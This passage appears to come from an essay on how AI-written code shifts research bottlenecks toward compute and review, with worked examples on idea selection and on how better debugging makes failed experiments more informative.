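If coding and debugging take half of a project's time, making them instant would at most double its speed. The other half might be spent waiting for runs or checking the code. Anthropic reports that human code review became a bottleneck once Claude was producing much more code.

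Good choices become more valuable once compute is the limit. Suppose a team thinks of 60 ideas a month. It has the compute to test 40 but only enough time to implement 30, so it tests the half that it rates highest. AI then takes over the coding, and the team can prepare 400 ideas but only has the compute to test 40, the top tenth.

Under the earlier assumptions, with gains that have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 point, the average true gain of the tested ideas is about 0.80ρ points for the top half and 1.75ρ for the top tenth, where ρ is the correlation between a researcher's ratings and the true gains. Testing only the top tenth instead of the top half raises the average from 0.24 to 0.53 points for a researcher with a correlation of 0.3, and from 0.56 to 1.23 for one with a correlation of 0.7, so the gap between the two more than doubles. This assumes the extra ideas are as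 good as the original 60. If people had already been putting their best ideas forward, the gap would grow by less.

Reliable debugging also makes failed experiments more informative. One researcher Owen interviewed asked what to conclude when an agent implements a method from a paper and reports failure, since the method may not work or the agent may have made a mistake. Suppose 30% of ideas work, and coding errors make 30% of tests fail regardless of whether the idea works. After a failed test, there is still an 11% chance that the idea works. If better debugging cut the share of tests spoiled by errors to 5%, that chance would fall to 2%, and the team could drop the idea with little need to repeat the test. This applies only at the scale tested, because an idea that fails in a small model might still work in a large one, even if the code is correct.
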